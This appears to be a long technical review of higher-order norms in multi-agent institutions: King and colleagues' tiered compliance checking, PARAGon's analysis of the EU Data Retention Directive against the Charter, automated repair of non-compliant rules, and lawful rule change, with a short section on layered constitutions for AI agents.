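Tier 0 consists of the agents and their surroundings, described by events and fluents. Tier 1 is an ordinary institution that governs the agents, such as the photograph contract. Tier 2 imposes second-order norms on tier 1, and in general tier i imposes ith-order norms on the tier below.

Letting one institution impose norms on another adds little to the formal model. A norm in force is already a fluent, so another norm can refer to it, and the usual definitions of discharge and violation still apply. In *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking*, King, De Vos and colleagues (2017) compare this approach with norms that only evaluate what has happened, such as "storing this data is good", and find that norms about norms are simpler to write when the state contains explicit obligations.

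The designer of each tier has a larger vocabulary than the designer of the tier below. If P¹ is the set of events and fluents that describe the agents' world, the vocabulary of each higher tier is:

`Pⁱ = Pⁱ⁻¹ ∪ N(Pⁱ⁻¹) ∪ Dⁱ⁻¹`

Here N(Pⁱ⁻¹) contains every obligation and prohibition that a designer could write in the vocabulary of the tier below, and Dⁱ⁻¹ contains the discharges and violations of that tier's norms. A tier-2 designer can therefore require or forbid three kinds of thing:

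- that a norm comes into force before some event
- that an event happens before a norm comes into force
- that one norm comes into force before another

The vocabulary also includes violations, so a designer could write `obl(viol(n), obl(pay_fine, d))`. This requires somebody to violate norm n before the lower institution imposes a duty to pay a fine.

Each tier above the first is also restricted to starting and ending norms of its own order. The policy cannot place an obligation directly on the provider or delete one that the contract has imposed. A forbidden obligation in the contract therefore remains in force, and the program records a violation by the contract.

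For each observed event, the program works upwards:

1. It runs tier 1 as usual, which produces a list of events and a new state.
2. It copies tier 1's discharges and violations into tier 2's list of events, and tier 1's norms into tier 2's state.
3. It runs tier 2, including the check for violations of second-order norms.
4. It repeats the process for any higher tiers.

When a norm ends in one tier, its copy disappears from the tier above. Only norms and their outcomes pass upwards, not ordinary facts, so King and colleagues had to repeat the contract's movement rules in the policy. If an institution does not recognise an event, the program substitutes an empty event, which keeps all the tiers synchronised without changing anything.

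### The provider's two demands

The first second-order norm protects sensitive places. With street B as the place, it reads:

```
pro(obl(provide_location(street_b, provider, requestor),
        leave(street_b, provider)),
    leave(street_b, provider))
```

The contract must not oblige the provider to disclose being in street B until the provider leaves it. The aim of the prohibition is itself a complete obligation, whose deadline for disclosing the location is the inner `leave`. The outer `leave` ends the prohibition. The policy imposes this norm when the provider enters a street on the sensitive list. A provider who was already in a clinic when the contract began would be unprotected unless the designer also put the prohibition in the initial state.

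The other norm concerns photographs. The policy imposes it when the requestor asks for one:

```
obl(accept_photo_request(street_a, provider, requestor),
    obl(provide_photo(street_a, provider, requestor),
        leave(street_a, provider)))
```

This means the provider must accept the request before the contract obliges them to supply the photograph. The contract's obligation is now the deadline instead of the aim.

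Although the formula begins with `obl`, it does not force the provider to accept anything. If the provider ignores the request and the contract imposes no obligation, the deadline never arrives and there is no violation. If the contract imposes the obligation without waiting for the provider to accept, the contract is at fault for the violation, even though only the provider could have performed the aim. The formula does not identify the party at fault, so a reader has to infer this from the norm's tier.

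### How the contract fails

King and colleagues ran the contract and the policy together on the three events described earlier. In the table, "acceptance norm" and "disclosure ban" stand for the two second-order norms.

| Observed event | Contract's norms afterwards | Policy's norms afterwards | Violation by the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requestor asks for a photograph of street A | Photograph obligation | Acceptance norm | None yet |
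| Provider enters street B | None | Disclosure ban | Acceptance norm |
| Requestor asks for the provider's location | Location obligation | Disclosure ban | None yet |
| No further event | Location obligation | None | Disclosure ban |

Each violation appears one step late because the program compares norms with the state at the start of a step. The request for a photograph brings both the photograph obligation and the acceptance norm into force. At the next step, the program finds that the acceptance norm's deadline has already arrived and the provider has not accepted.

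The contract cannot comply with the acceptance norm, whatever the provider does. The provider must accept strictly before the deadline, but the contract leaves no time for this between the request and the obligation, so even an immediate acceptance would be too late.

Entering street B adds two violations to the policy's list of events. The contract has broken the acceptance norm, and the provider has broken the photograph obligation by leaving street A. The program copied the provider's violation up from the contract. King and colleagues count only the violations that do not already appear in a lower tier, to avoid blaming the contract for the provider's behaviour.

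The request for the provider's location is an event in the contract but not in the policy. It affects the policy only through the location obligation, which the program copies from the contract up to the policy, and the copied obligation is enough to break the disclosure ban.

The last row of the table shows that the ban gives little protection once a contract is running. The violation ends the ban, but the obligation to disclose street B remains in force. A provider who had already signed would have to reveal the location or break the contract. The check is therefore most useful before signing, when the provider can still reject the contract or use the list of violations to ask for changes.

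### One trace or all traces

A single trace can prove that a contract does not comply, which is enough to reject it, but signing it safely requires checking more traces because a violation may not appear in every one. If the provider had stayed in street A, for example, the disclosure ban would never have come into force, and the contract's requirement to disclose locations would have looked harmless.

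For a full check, the solver searches all traces of a fixed length for violations of second-order or higher norms. Each trace with a violation is an example of how the contract can break the policy. If the solver finds none, the contract complies in every trace of that length.

King also describes a compromise in which the designer fixes part of a trace and the solver tries every way of completing it, which keeps the search smaller. For example, the provider could fix the visit to the clinic and let the solver vary what the requestor does. The published run of the photograph contract covers only the three-event trace, so it shows that the check gives the intended results but not that a full check would be fast enough for a long contract.

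### Permissions that cancel lower rules

In Boella and van der Torre's hierarchies of authority (2003), a permission from a higher authority cancels a conflicting obligation from a lower one. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) illustrates this with a story by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin. A ruler called Rex appoints a minister, who can make laws but cannot change Rex's. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays, and the minister then bans hunting for the whole week. The ban applies every day except Saturday.

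King and colleagues could not represent Rex's permission, because they treat anything not prohibited as permitted, so permitting something nobody has banned makes no difference. In Boella and van der Torre's model, such a permission can matter later, because it blocks bans that a lower authority has yet to issue. They call it weakly but not strongly redundant, because removing it would change nothing now but might change the outcome after someone adds more norms.

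To work out which norms apply, the model finds the largest sets of norms that are consistent in the situation, then selects those with higher-ranking norms. On Saturday, the minister's ban conflicts with Rex's permission, so no consistent set contains both. Rex outranks the minister, so the permission applies. On Monday the permission does not apply, so the ban stands. The model tests each permission separately, because someone can have permission to stay and permission to leave without being able to do both at once. Each authority also has an area of competence, the set of things it can permit or forbid.

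Both of the provider's demands could take this form. The policy would permit the provider to withhold their location when they are in a sensitive place, and a photograph until they had accepted the request. The contract's obligations would have no effect in those cases, which would protect the provider even if nobody had checked the contract in advance. However, the requestor might not realise that part of the contract had no effect, since there would be no violation to report.

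Permissions also don't help the company that wants payment for photographs, because a permission can remove a duty from a contract but cannot require the contract to include one. The company could impose the duty to pay by its own authority, but it would then be writing the contract's terms itself, which subsidiarity is supposed to avoid.

Legal systems use both methods. As King and colleagues note, a higher authority can respond to a non-compliant law by annulling it or by fining the government responsible. Cancelling a rule seems better when it would do immediate harm, such as by exposing a patient's location. Breakable norms are more useful when the designer could fix the problem in several ways, or when the fault is a missing rule.

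The logic of such hierarchies still has gaps. In 2008, Hansen and van der Torre noted that nobody had yet studied the proof theory of permissions that act as exceptions. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) examine obligations that permissions can override, but leave hierarchies of norms for later research.

### Nested institutions

The political economist Elinor Ostrom identified eight design principles for communities that manage a shared resource, such as a fishery, over a long time. One principle is to nest small institutions inside larger ones. Diaconescu and Pitt based their "holonic" institutions on this idea. The name comes from "holon", the writer Arthur Koestler's word for something that is both a whole and part of a larger whole.

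Diaconescu and Pitt apply the idea to energy. In King's account, each small housing community has its own rules for producing and using electricity. Communities can share energy to make the supply more stable, but only if their rules are compatible. An overarching institution is responsible for ensuring that they are.

Suppose two communities share a cable, and each obliges its members to charge their cars at 6 p.m. Either rule would be harmless alone, but together they overload the cable. A nested structure shows which institution is responsible for the cable, but does not by itself determine what that institution may do. The institution could cancel one of the rules, as Rex's permission cancels part of the minister's ban. It could also impose a second-order norm that forbids both communities from requiring charging at that hour, and let each choose another time.

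Nesting and higher-order norms serve different purposes, so a designer could combine them. Nesting lets many institutions exist side by side within a larger one, which King and colleagues' 2015 model does not allow. Higher-order norms specify what the larger institution requires of the smaller ones and when a smaller one has failed to comply.

### Layered constitutions for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 arrange the rules for AI agents in layers or give the agents a constitution. Some of these only rank the rules, so that an agent knows which one to follow when two conflict. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes four layers: global rules for every agent in a system, rules for one workflow, rules for one agent's role, and temporary rules for particular situations. Before it acts, an agent must satisfy the rules in every layer that applies, and the higher layer takes precedence in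 any conflict. People who write rules for a workflow can therefore extend the global rules, but the ranking automatically prevents them from overriding those rules.

The comparison with Rex also shows an ambiguity about whether a lower-level rule can forbid what a higher-level rule permits. Suppose a global rule permits agents to email customers, and a workflow rule forbids it. If the agent has to satisfy every layer, it must not send the email. If the global permission counts as conflicting with the ban, the permission takes precedence and the agent may send it. The stricter reading is safer, but it would prevent a higher authority from ever guaranteeing an agent's freedom to act.

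*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) also uses a ranking. Its constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language, and agents follow the applicable rule with the highest priority. The method searches automatically for constitutions that keep a simulated society stable. This search evaluates each constitution from outside, but by its results, so a bad constitution does poorly without violating any norm.

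Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, comes closer to having institutions govern one another. Ruan borrows a scheme of sixteen types of institution from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. In this scheme, values constrain the rules of governance, which constrain economic activity. Ruan presents it as a specification of the institutions that a society of agents needs, and expects software to enforce it where the society runs on a blockchain. Ruan compared the scheme with OpenClaw, a network of AI agents that separate users run over the internet, and found public evidence of at most 19% of the 64 functions on the scheme's checklist.

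Ghoroghi's constitution for buildings contains higher-order rules. It governs how people make, amend and repeal lower rules, such as tariffs and permitted temperature ranges, and is harder to amend than they are. For example, a tenant's agent has the power to relax the temperature range by up to one degree. Ghoroghi suggests putting a rule in the constitution if letting the people present change it could, at worst, do more harm to others, typically people who are absent or not yet born, than the rigidity and delay of protecting it would.

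However, Ghoroghi enforces the constitution by blocking commands that do not comply, so its higher-order rules act as limits on power. By contrast, a designer can break King and colleagues' norms, and the violation is then recorded. None of the four proposals defines a constitution in terms of norms that can be broken in this way.

A ranking may be all an agent needs to choose an action, but if a global rule keeps overriding a workflow rule, the workflow rule's author may never find out. A ranking also cannot detect that a rule is missing. Suppose a company wants every workflow to have its own rule requiring approval for payments, but lets each team decide who gives the approval. A second-order norm could express this as `obl(obl(get_approval, make_payment), start_workflow)`. If a team started its workflow without such a rule, the program would report a violation before any payment.

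### Limits of the model

King and colleagues allow only one institution in each tier. A real phone could hold many contracts at once, and data protection law would govern each of them alongside the owner's policy. King explains that political scientists distinguish systems in which each institution has a single superior from systems in which it may have several. With several superiors, one may require a norm that another forbids, and the 2015 model cannot represent this conflict. Tingting Li, one of its authors, had earlier used InstAL to detect conflicts between interacting institutions, but none of those institutions governed another.

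The evidence for the model is also limited. The case is invented and involves two agents and two second-order norms. It shows that the definitions work as intended, but not that phone owners could write such policies correctly or would be better off with them. In 2015 King still planned to test the benefits by simulation. The framework also had no way to represent punishing an institution that fails to comply.

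The program also cannot find a violation unless some event triggers the faulty rule. King and colleagues point out that EU directives work differently, because a national law as a whole can breach a directive before anyone has applied that law. A full check reduces but does not remove this difference, because some clauses may take effect only in longer traces.

López and Luck's legislative norms avoid this problem by regulating the creation and abolition of rules, so adding a forbidden clause would immediately be a violation. But a change that looks harmless may have bad effects in combination with other rules. King and colleagues' method can detect those effects because it examines the obligations that the rules produce together.

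The method also depends heavily on wording. The disclosure ban covers only an obligation to disclose street B before leaving it. If the requestor changed the deadline to entering another street, the contract would impose a different obligation, and the program would report no violation. The provider could prevent this by banning the obligation with every deadline in the vocabulary. But a contract that doesn't mention disclosure can still oblige the provider to send a photograph of street B, which also reveals where the provider is. To detect that, the program would need a rule that sending a photograph of a place counts as disclosing one's location.

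## Checking concrete rules against abstract ones

If the provider's policy forbids disclosing its location, a contract that requires sending a photograph that reveals the location violates the policy. To detect this, a program needs a rule that sending the photograph counts as disclosing the location. It must also apply that rule to norms, so that an obligation to send the photograph counts as an obligation to disclose the location.

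Checking laws requires the same kind of inference, because higher laws tend to be abstract. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and requires fair processing of personal data, but it does not mention phone records. King developed PARAGon, a framework for checking concrete laws against abstract ones. King and colleagues published a revised version in 2017 and applied it to an EU directive that the Court of Justice had declared invalid in 2014.

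### When one norm counts as another

PARAGon keeps the events, fluents and functions of the earlier model and adds a function, D. D determines which fluents count as other fluents, as G does for events. Norms are fluents too, so D can classify a norm directly. For example, an obligation to process data without consent can count as unfair processing. Inertia does not apply to the fluents that D produces, which are true only while the underlying fluent and the rule's condition are true.

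PARAGon also restores InstAL's power fluent and, unlike the 2015 model, lets an institution have several superiors. The legal case uses only a chain of three institutions.

Designers do not have to write a separate rule for every norm, because PARAGon derives many of the links itself. King calls this "deontological counts-as". It has one rule for obligations and another for prohibitions:

- If a counts as b in the current state, then obl(a, d) counts as obl(b, d).
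- If a₁, …, aₙ are all the things that count as b, then pro(a₁, d), …, pro(aₙ, d) together count as pro(b, d).

Suppose storing phone records and storing the content of calls both count as storing personal data. Anyone who obeys an obligation to store phone records will store personal data, so that obligation counts as an obligation to store personal data. But a ban on storing content does not count as a ban on storing personal data, because companies could still store phone records. Only bans on both would count as a ban on storing personal data.

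The rule for prohibitions works because constitutive rules create the things they define. In the model, an act can count as storing personal data only under one of the listed rules, so a law that bans every listed act leaves no other way to store it. Ordinary causes don't work this way, since rain makes grass wet but a sprinkler can too.

PARAGon applies both rules to norms inside other norms. For example, if an obligation to store phone records counts as an obligation to store personal data, then a directive that requires countries to impose the first obligation also requires them to impose the second.

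Deadlines can become more abstract too. Both obl(a, d) and pro(d, a) forbid d from coming before a, so PARAGon treats them as equivalent and handles the deadline of an obligation like the aim of a prohibition. This required changing how ties are treated, so an aim reached exactly at the deadline now fulfils an obligation and no longer breaks a prohibition. Designers can therefore use "now" as a deadline for something required immediately, and can also use "never" for a prohibition with no end.

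A higher institution could avoid all this by listing every concrete act it forbids. King and colleagues point out that such a list could be very long, and that designers would have to extend it whenever a new constitutive rule created another way to do something forbidden.

### Can one description replace another?

Replacing one description with another inside an obligation is not always valid. King and colleagues discuss a similar problem Searle described for beliefs. John may believe that King Arthur slew Sir Lancelot. Even if Lancelot never existed, it does not follow that John believes Arthur slew somebody who never existed. Similarly, a lawmaker who requires companies to store phone records might deny having required them to store personal data.

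To deal with this, King and colleagues assume that if an institution contains a rule that phone records count as personal data, its designers also require phone records to count as personal data. That is reasonable within a single law. In the legal case, however, the constitutive rule is in the Charter and the obligation is in the directive, whose drafters might have rejected the rule. That may not matter to a court, since lower lawmakers cannot choose their own reading of a higher law. But the inference then depends on the Charter's authority over the directive as well as on logic.

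They also assume that shared terms have the same meaning at every level. If the directive and the Charter used "metadata" for different things, the program would treat the two meanings as the same.

### Three layers of law on phone records

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required EU countries to make phone and internet companies store metadata about communications, such as who contacted whom, when and where. Companies had to keep it for between six months and two years for use in criminal investigations. The directive did not permit them to keep the content of the communications. The United Kingdom implemented the directive in 2009 through its Data Retention Regulations.

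King formalised a few articles from each of the three laws. The UK Regulations are at the bottom and govern companies directly:

- When somebody uses a communications service, the company must store the metadata immediately.
- The company must not delete the metadata for 12 months, and must delete it by the end of month 13.
- When a law enforcement officer requests the data, the company must provide it within one month.
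- A company that fails to provide it must pay a fine.

The directive, in the middle, contains norms about national law. For example, its requirement that countries make companies store metadata becomes `obl(obl(store(metadata), now), now)`, which omits the names of the company and the user. King represented the Charter, at the top, as four prohibitions with no end date, against disrespecting privacy, leaving data unprotected, processing data unfairly, and processing it outside the control of an independent authority.

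Constitutive rules connect the levels. In the directive, paying a fine counts as being punished, and the end of one month counts as undue delay. In the Charter, storing metadata counts as storing personal data. King treats a court's interpretations as part of the higher law and bases some of the Charter's rules on the Court of Justice's 2014 judgment.

### From a phone call to unfair processing

Suppose a user called Ada makes a phone call without having consented to the storage of her data. The call triggers the directive's norm about storing metadata. PARAGon copies that norm up to the Charter and then reinterprets it in steps:

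1. The norm from the directive is `obl(obl(store(metadata), now), now)`.
2. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data, so the norm also counts as `obl(obl(store(personal), now), now)`.
3. Ada has not consented, so storing her personal data counts as processing it without consent. This gives `obl(obl(process_without_consent, now), now)`.
4. An obligation to process data without consent counts as unfair processing, which gives `obl(unfair_processing, now)`.
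5. An obligation to process data unfairly also counts as unfair processing, so the fluent `unfair_processing` becomes true.
6. The Charter contains `pro(unfair_processing, never)`, so the program reports a violation.

Steps 2 and 3 apply the general rule for obligations, first to the inner obligation and then to the outer one. Steps 4 and 5 use the function D. Step 5 is necessary because the articles King chose from the Charter do not mention obligations that other laws impose. King therefore treats a law that requires unfair processing as a case of unfair processing, whether or not any company has obeyed it.

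This makes sense when judging a law, but King also applies it to safeguards, so an obligation to anonymise data counts as the data being anonymised. The program would therefore treat the data as protected even if the company ignored the obligation.

### What the program concluded

King and colleagues ran the three laws on a trace of 17 events. Ada uses her provider's service, the provider stores the metadata, and Charles, a law enforcement officer, requests it. Ada then signs a consent form and uses the service again, and the provider stores the new metadata. The remaining events change other conditions, such as where the provider keeps its data and who is under investigation.

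The program reported that the UK Regulations complied with the directive throughout this trace, partly because compliance was written into its rules. Under UK law, metadata was kept for 12 to 13 months, within the directive's range of 6 to 24. Instead of comparing these numbers, the program used a handwritten rule under which those two particular deletion norms count as ensuring retention for the required period. If the UK had chosen 10 and 11 months, the program would have reported a violation until somebody added another rule.

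The result on handing over data depends even more on King's choices. The article of the UK Regulations that King formalised requires companies to be able to provide data "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. King represented this as one month, and also wrote the rule that makes one month count as undue delay under the directive. The two laws match on this point because King chose both figures.

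The directive also requires national law to ban the storage of content. In the run, UK law has separate bans on storing email texts, email subject lines, text messages and voice recordings, which together count as a ban on storing content. When Ada consents to the storage of voice recordings, the ban on storing them ends, and so does the general ban. The program reports no violation, because the directive's requirement had the deadline "now" and ended as soon as UK law first met it. To keep the requirement in force, a designer would have to add a rule that renews it.

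The directive itself did not comply with the Charter. The table shows the result each time Ada used the service.

| Prohibited by the Charter | What counts as it | Exception | First use, without consent | Second use, with consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrespect for privacy | Obligation to store personal data | None | Violation | Violation |
| Unprotected data | Obligation to store data | Data is anonymised | Violation | Violation |
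| Unfair processing | Obligation to process data without consent | Person has consented | Violation | No violation |
| No independent control | Obligation to store personal data | Law bans storage outside the EU | Violation | Violation |

Ada's consent stops the derivation at step 3, so the second use does not count as unfair processing. The same obligation can therefore comply with a higher norm in one situation and violate it in another. Each of the Charter's four prohibitions would normally end once violated, so further rules bring it back into force.

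King and colleagues also say that the trace ends without the violation concerning independent control because an official has banned storage outside the EU. The rules do imply that such a ban would prevent the violation, but the run does not test this. Nobody uses the service after the ban, so no new obligation to store metadata arises, and the program would have reported no violation even without the ban. Adding one more phone call to the end of the trace would test the claim.

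The run also does not isolate the directive as the source of the violations. The Charter's state includes the UK's own obligation to store metadata, which counts as unfair processing through a shorter version of the same derivation. A designer could run the directive and the Charter without the UK Regulations to find out whether the directive alone violates the Charter.

### What the proofs establish

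King and colleagues prove that their translation into answer set programming, like InstAL's, is sound and complete. The program therefore reports every violation that the definitions imply and no others.

The proofs compare the program with the definitions, so they cannot show that the definitions are right. As printed, the definition of deontological counts-as omits the requirement that a constitutive rule's condition be true in the current state. A program that matched this definition would wrongly ignore Ada's consent. The explanation and the run both take consent into account, so the omission is probably a slip in the text.

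As with InstAL, a designer can supply the wrong rules. One code example in the paper has the rule for unfair processing backwards, so that unfair processing creates an obligation to process data without consent. A program containing that rule could be a faithful translation of the institution as specified, even though nobody wanted the institution to work that way.

Another risk is that a contradiction in the rules could be mistaken for compliance. Suppose that A counts as B only if B is not true. If A is true, the program has no consistent answer, which King and colleagues regard as a fault for the designer to fix. A full check counts a law as compliant if the solver finds no trace with a violation, but the solver may find none only because the rules contradict each other. The designer should therefore first check that the rules have answer sets when the solver is not restricted to traces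 with violations.

Norms about norms also make the program larger. The upper limit that King and colleagues give for its size grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, partly because each norm can be written in several equivalent ways. The legal case needed only two levels of nesting and a few people.

### The Court's reasons

The program's result matched the Court of Justice's conclusion that the directive was incompatible with the Charter. This is weak evidence that PARAGon can predict legal decisions, since King took some of the rules from the judgment the program was meant to reproduce. The case is better evidence that the framework can represent a complicated legal argument and carry it through several levels.

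The program's reasons also differ from the Court's. In *Digital Rights Ireland* the Court relied mainly on proportionality, whereas King and colleagues describe the judgment as based on the lack of consent. The Court found that storing the data interfered seriously with privacy and data protection, but accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. Article 52 of the Charter allows limits on rights if they are necessary and proportionate. The directive failed that test because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime, and did not adequately limit the authorities' access to the data. The Court also objected that the directive did not require companies to keep the data in the EU, the only point on which the program's reasoning closely follows the judgment.

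Article 8 of the Charter permits data processing based on consent or on "some other legitimate basis laid down by law". A company that stores data because a statute requires it could rely on the second basis, and a court would then have to decide whether the statute was legitimate. The formal rules omit this basis, so every obligation to process data without consent counts as unfair.

The difference matters for other laws. Suppose a directive required companies to store the phone records of kidnapping suspects for one week, with a judge's approval. King's rules count any obligation to store personal data as disrespect for privacy, so this directive would violate the Charter too, though it might well be lawful under a proportionality test.

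### Where the legal judgement goes

A critic could therefore object that PARAGon automates the easy part of the problem. A computer can easily find the violation once somebody has decided that an obligation to store phone records counts as disrespect for privacy. Making that decision is the hard part, and a person has to do it before the program runs.

Some parts of a proportionality test could become conditions in the rules. For example, the privacy rule could apply only to laws that cover people with no link to serious crime or give the authorities access without a judge's approval. But courts also weigh safeguards against one another, and a strict limit on access may make up for a longer storage period. A designer could add a fluent called "proportionate", but someone would still have to decide when it is true.

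King defends formalisation by arguing that it exposes concepts so that people can question them. This defence is good but incomplete. The thesis links its rules to the articles they represent, so a lawyer who can read the notation can see that the privacy rule has no exception and that nothing represents Article 52. The lawyer can then propose a different rule and rerun the program to see whether the verdict changes.

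That benefit depends on someone reading the rules, but King also says that users of the framework don't need to understand how it reaches its decisions. A government official who received only the verdict would not learn that it depended on a disputed interpretation of "privacy".

King acknowledges that lawmakers can use the framework to predict a court's decision only if they and the court use the same rules, including unwritten interpretations. In a contested case they often do not. Even experts who formalise the same text can produce very different rules, as the three coders of the Australian Copyright Act did. A better test would be for several lawyers to write their constitutive rules independently before a court ruled. If their rules led the program to different verdicts, the lawyers could trace the disagreement to particular rules and argue about those.

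## Repairing rules and changing them lawfully

When a contract fails a compliance check, the designer learns which norm it broke and on which trace, but still has to work out what to change. A program can search for an edit that fixes the failure, but the edit takes effect only if somebody with the power to amend the contract makes it, and the rules about who has that power can change too. King studied both how to find such edits and who has the power to make them.

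### Searching for the smallest edit

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that finds general rules to fit given examples. It can also revise existing rules. Corapi and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that all birds fly. A penguin contradicts the rule, and adding the condition "not a penguin" corrects it in one edit. They used the same method to help people design institutions. The designer writes use cases, each consisting of a trace and the outcome it should have. If the rules produce a different outcome, the program suggests the smallest set of edits that would produce the intended one.

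King and colleagues adapted the method to repair an institution that breaks the norms of a higher one. The program needs four inputs, which for the photograph contract would be:

- the rules it may edit, which are those of the contract
- the rules and facts it must leave alone, including the provider's policy and the trace on which the contract failed
- a constraint that no norm of the policy may be violated on that trace
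- a description of the rules it may write, such as which events and fluents their conditions can mention

The constraint includes norms that the contract already obeyed, so the program cannot fix one violation by causing another on the same trace. The description of possible rules determines how long the search takes. Corapi and colleagues leave this description to the designer, who has to balance a wide choice of edits against computing time.

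The search itself uses answer set programming. The program adds a switch to every rule that it may edit. In simplified form, the photograph rule becomes:

```
initiated(photo_obligation, Now) :-
    occurred(request_photo, Now),
    not deleted(photo_rule).
```

The solver can disable the rule by making `deleted(photo_rule)` true. Other switches add or remove a single condition, or add a new rule. Each answer set contains one combination of edits and its results. The constraint discards every combination that leaves a violation, the solver ranks the rest by penalty, and the designer chooses from those with the lowest.

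Researchers have measured the size of a repair in two ways. Corapi and colleagues count edits, where deleting a rule, adding a condition or removing a condition each counts as one. King, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Revising Institutions Governed by Institutions for Compliant Regulations*, minimise the change in outcomes instead. As King's thesis explains, the program compares the institution's states along the trace before and after the repair, and counts every fluent that appears in only one of them. This is meant to keep the repaired institution close to what the designer wanted, since a small edit can have large effects.

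### Two repairs of the photograph contract

The contract broke the policy by requiring a photograph before the provider had accepted the request, and by requiring the provider's location in a sensitive place. The program found several ways to repair the contract, and King and colleagues show one for each violation.

For the location, the repair adds a condition to the existing rule. With street B as the place, and leaving out some housekeeping, the rule becomes:

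```
initiated(obl(provide_location(street_b, provider, requestor),
              leave(street_b, provider)), contract, Now) :-
    occurred(request_location(requestor, provider), contract, Now),
    holdsat(at(street_b, provider), contract, Now),
    not holdsat(sensitive(street_b), contract, Now).
```

A request that arrives while the provider is in street B no longer creates an obligation. Requests in ordinary streets work as before.

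For the photograph, King and colleagues describe a replacement. They say the program removes the condition that the requestor has asked for a photograph, and puts in its place the condition that the provider has accepted. But the rule they print contains both:

```
initiated(obl(provide_photo(street_a, provider, requestor),
              leave(street_a, provider)), contract, Now) :-
    occurred(request_photo(street_a, requestor, provider), contract, Now),
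    occurred(accept_request(street_a, requestor, provider), contract, Now).
```

This rule requires the request and the acceptance to happen in the same step, but they are separate messages and the program accepts only one outside event per step. The rule therefore never creates an obligation. The contract would comply with the policy, but the requestor would never be entitled to a photograph.

The extra condition may be a printing mistake, but a search that counts edits could also have produced it, because the printed rule is one edit away from the original and the replacement in the text takes two edits. Removing the line about the request gives the rule that King and colleagues describe.

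### An app that records sound

King's thesis repairs a second set of rules, for an app that collects sound recordings from people's phones. Users must share their location on request, must not switch off their microphones while they take part, and must pay a fine if they violate a norm. A government institution imposes norms on the app's rules. The app may not fine anyone before a real violation, forbid users from switching off their microphones in a private place, or require children under 14 to share their location.

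King ran the two institutions on three events. A user called Ada enters street B, which is private. The app then asks for Ada's location, and finally for that of Bertrand, a child. The app's rules broke all three of the government's norms.

| What the app's rules did | Repair |
|---|---|
| Fined Ada, because a faulty rule treated entering any street as a violation | Delete the faulty rule |
| Forbade Ada to switch off the microphone in street B | Add two rules, which end the ban when a user enters a private place and restart it when they leave |
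| Obliged Bertrand to share his location | Add the condition that the user is not a child |

The choice of repair for the microphone ban depends on whether a program counts edits to the rules or changes in outcomes. Deleting the ban would take one edit, while the suggested repair adds two rules. But deletion would also lift the ban for Bertrand, who is not in a private place. It would remove the ban on both users from all four states (the initial state and the three that follow), which makes eight changes. The two new rules remove the ban only for Ada, and only in the three states after she enters street B, which makes three changes. A program that counts changes in outcomes therefore selects the longer repair.

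To keep the computation manageable, King searched for repairs to one violation at a time, then tested the suggestions together, and limited the number of new rules. The search is certain to find the lowest-cost repair within those limits, but a lower-cost one may exist outside them. King printed the repairs that seemed most intuitive, without reporting how many the program found or the cost of each. The case shows that the program suggests some sensible repairs, but not how many poor ones a designer would have to read through.

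The method also covers only institutions that describe the world in the same terms. In PARAGon, editing a rule about what counts as personal data would change which obligations count as obligations to store personal data. The program would have to redo that classification for every edit it tried.

### Repairs that pass the test but fail elsewhere

A repair only has to work on the traces given to the program, so it can fail on others. Suppose a repair makes the photograph obligation begin when the provider accepts a request, as King and colleagues intended. The requestor asks for a photograph, the provider accepts, and the requestor asks again before the photograph arrives. The second request triggers a new norm that requires the provider to accept before the photograph obligation exists. That obligation already exists because of the first acceptance, so the program reports a violation unless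 the provider accepts again at once. The fault is arguably in the policy's wording, but the program can edit only the contract.

The microphone repair would fail if the app's users had two adjacent private streets. Walking between them counts as leaving a private place and entering one in the same step, so that step both ends and restarts the ban. The program removes ended fluents before it adds new ones, so the ban would be back in force while the user was still in a private place.

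To look for such failures, a designer can run a full check on the repaired rules, add any failing trace to the inputs and repeat the search.

A repair can also make a contract comply on every trace and still be useless. In the trace on which the photograph contract failed, the provider never accepts the request. The obligation to supply a photograph therefore never arises on that trace, whether the repair deletes the photograph rule or makes it depend on acceptance. The two repairs tie if they are compared by how much they change outcomes. King's program breaks ties in favour of deleting rules and conditions over adding them, so it would recommend a contract under which nobody ever has to supply a photograph.

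King's constraints specify only what must not happen, while Corapi and colleagues' use cases can also specify what must happen. A designer could add a use case in which the requestor asks, the provider accepts and the photograph obligation follows. That would rule out both the deletion and the printed rule that never takes effect.

### Rules for changing rules

A good repair still has to be put into force. If both parties have signed the photograph contract, the requestor cannot rewrite it alone. The contract might provide that an agreement between them counts as an amendment. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) models provisions like this as constitutive rules of the form "A counts as modifying a rule in context C".

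Their model gives every rule a name and a fluent that records whether the rule is active. The event `mod(act, r, t)` activates rule r from time t, and `mod(deact, r, t)` deactivates it from time t. This time can be in the past, present or future.

Such rules confer powers, unlike higher-order norms, which a designer can break. If someone without the power tries to change a rule, the rule stays as it was.

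Changing rules lawfully is difficult because a change depends on a context that the change itself may alter. In an example from the paper, Ada and Bertrand govern together and can change any rule if both vote for the change and neither is a criminal. They adopt a rule that makes anyone found guilty a criminal. Bertrand is then found guilty. When they vote to repeal the rule, the vote has no effect, because the rule has made Bertrand a criminal.

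Retroactive rule changes can create a paradox. Suppose a parliament votes to abolish its own power to repeal rules, with effect from the beginning. If the vote succeeds, the parliament never had that power, so the vote cannot have succeeded.

### Rewriting history in versions

King and colleagues solve this by keeping several versions of an institution's history. Within a version, the institution moves from state to state as events occur. When somebody changes a rule, the institution moves to a new version, and the model recomputes the history from the initial state. For example, if a parliament votes on Wednesday for a rule that takes effect from the previous Monday, the rule is active from Monday in the new version, and the old version is unchanged.

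A change with a future effective date also starts a new version on the day of the vote, but the rule stays inactive until the effective date. A later vote can cancel the change before then. None of the paper's five case studies includes a change with a future date.

The choice of date would matter to a provider who is already in street B when the parties repair the contract. If the new condition applies only from the time of the repair, the existing obligation to disclose the location remains, but if the parties backdate the change to before the request, the new version contains no such obligation.

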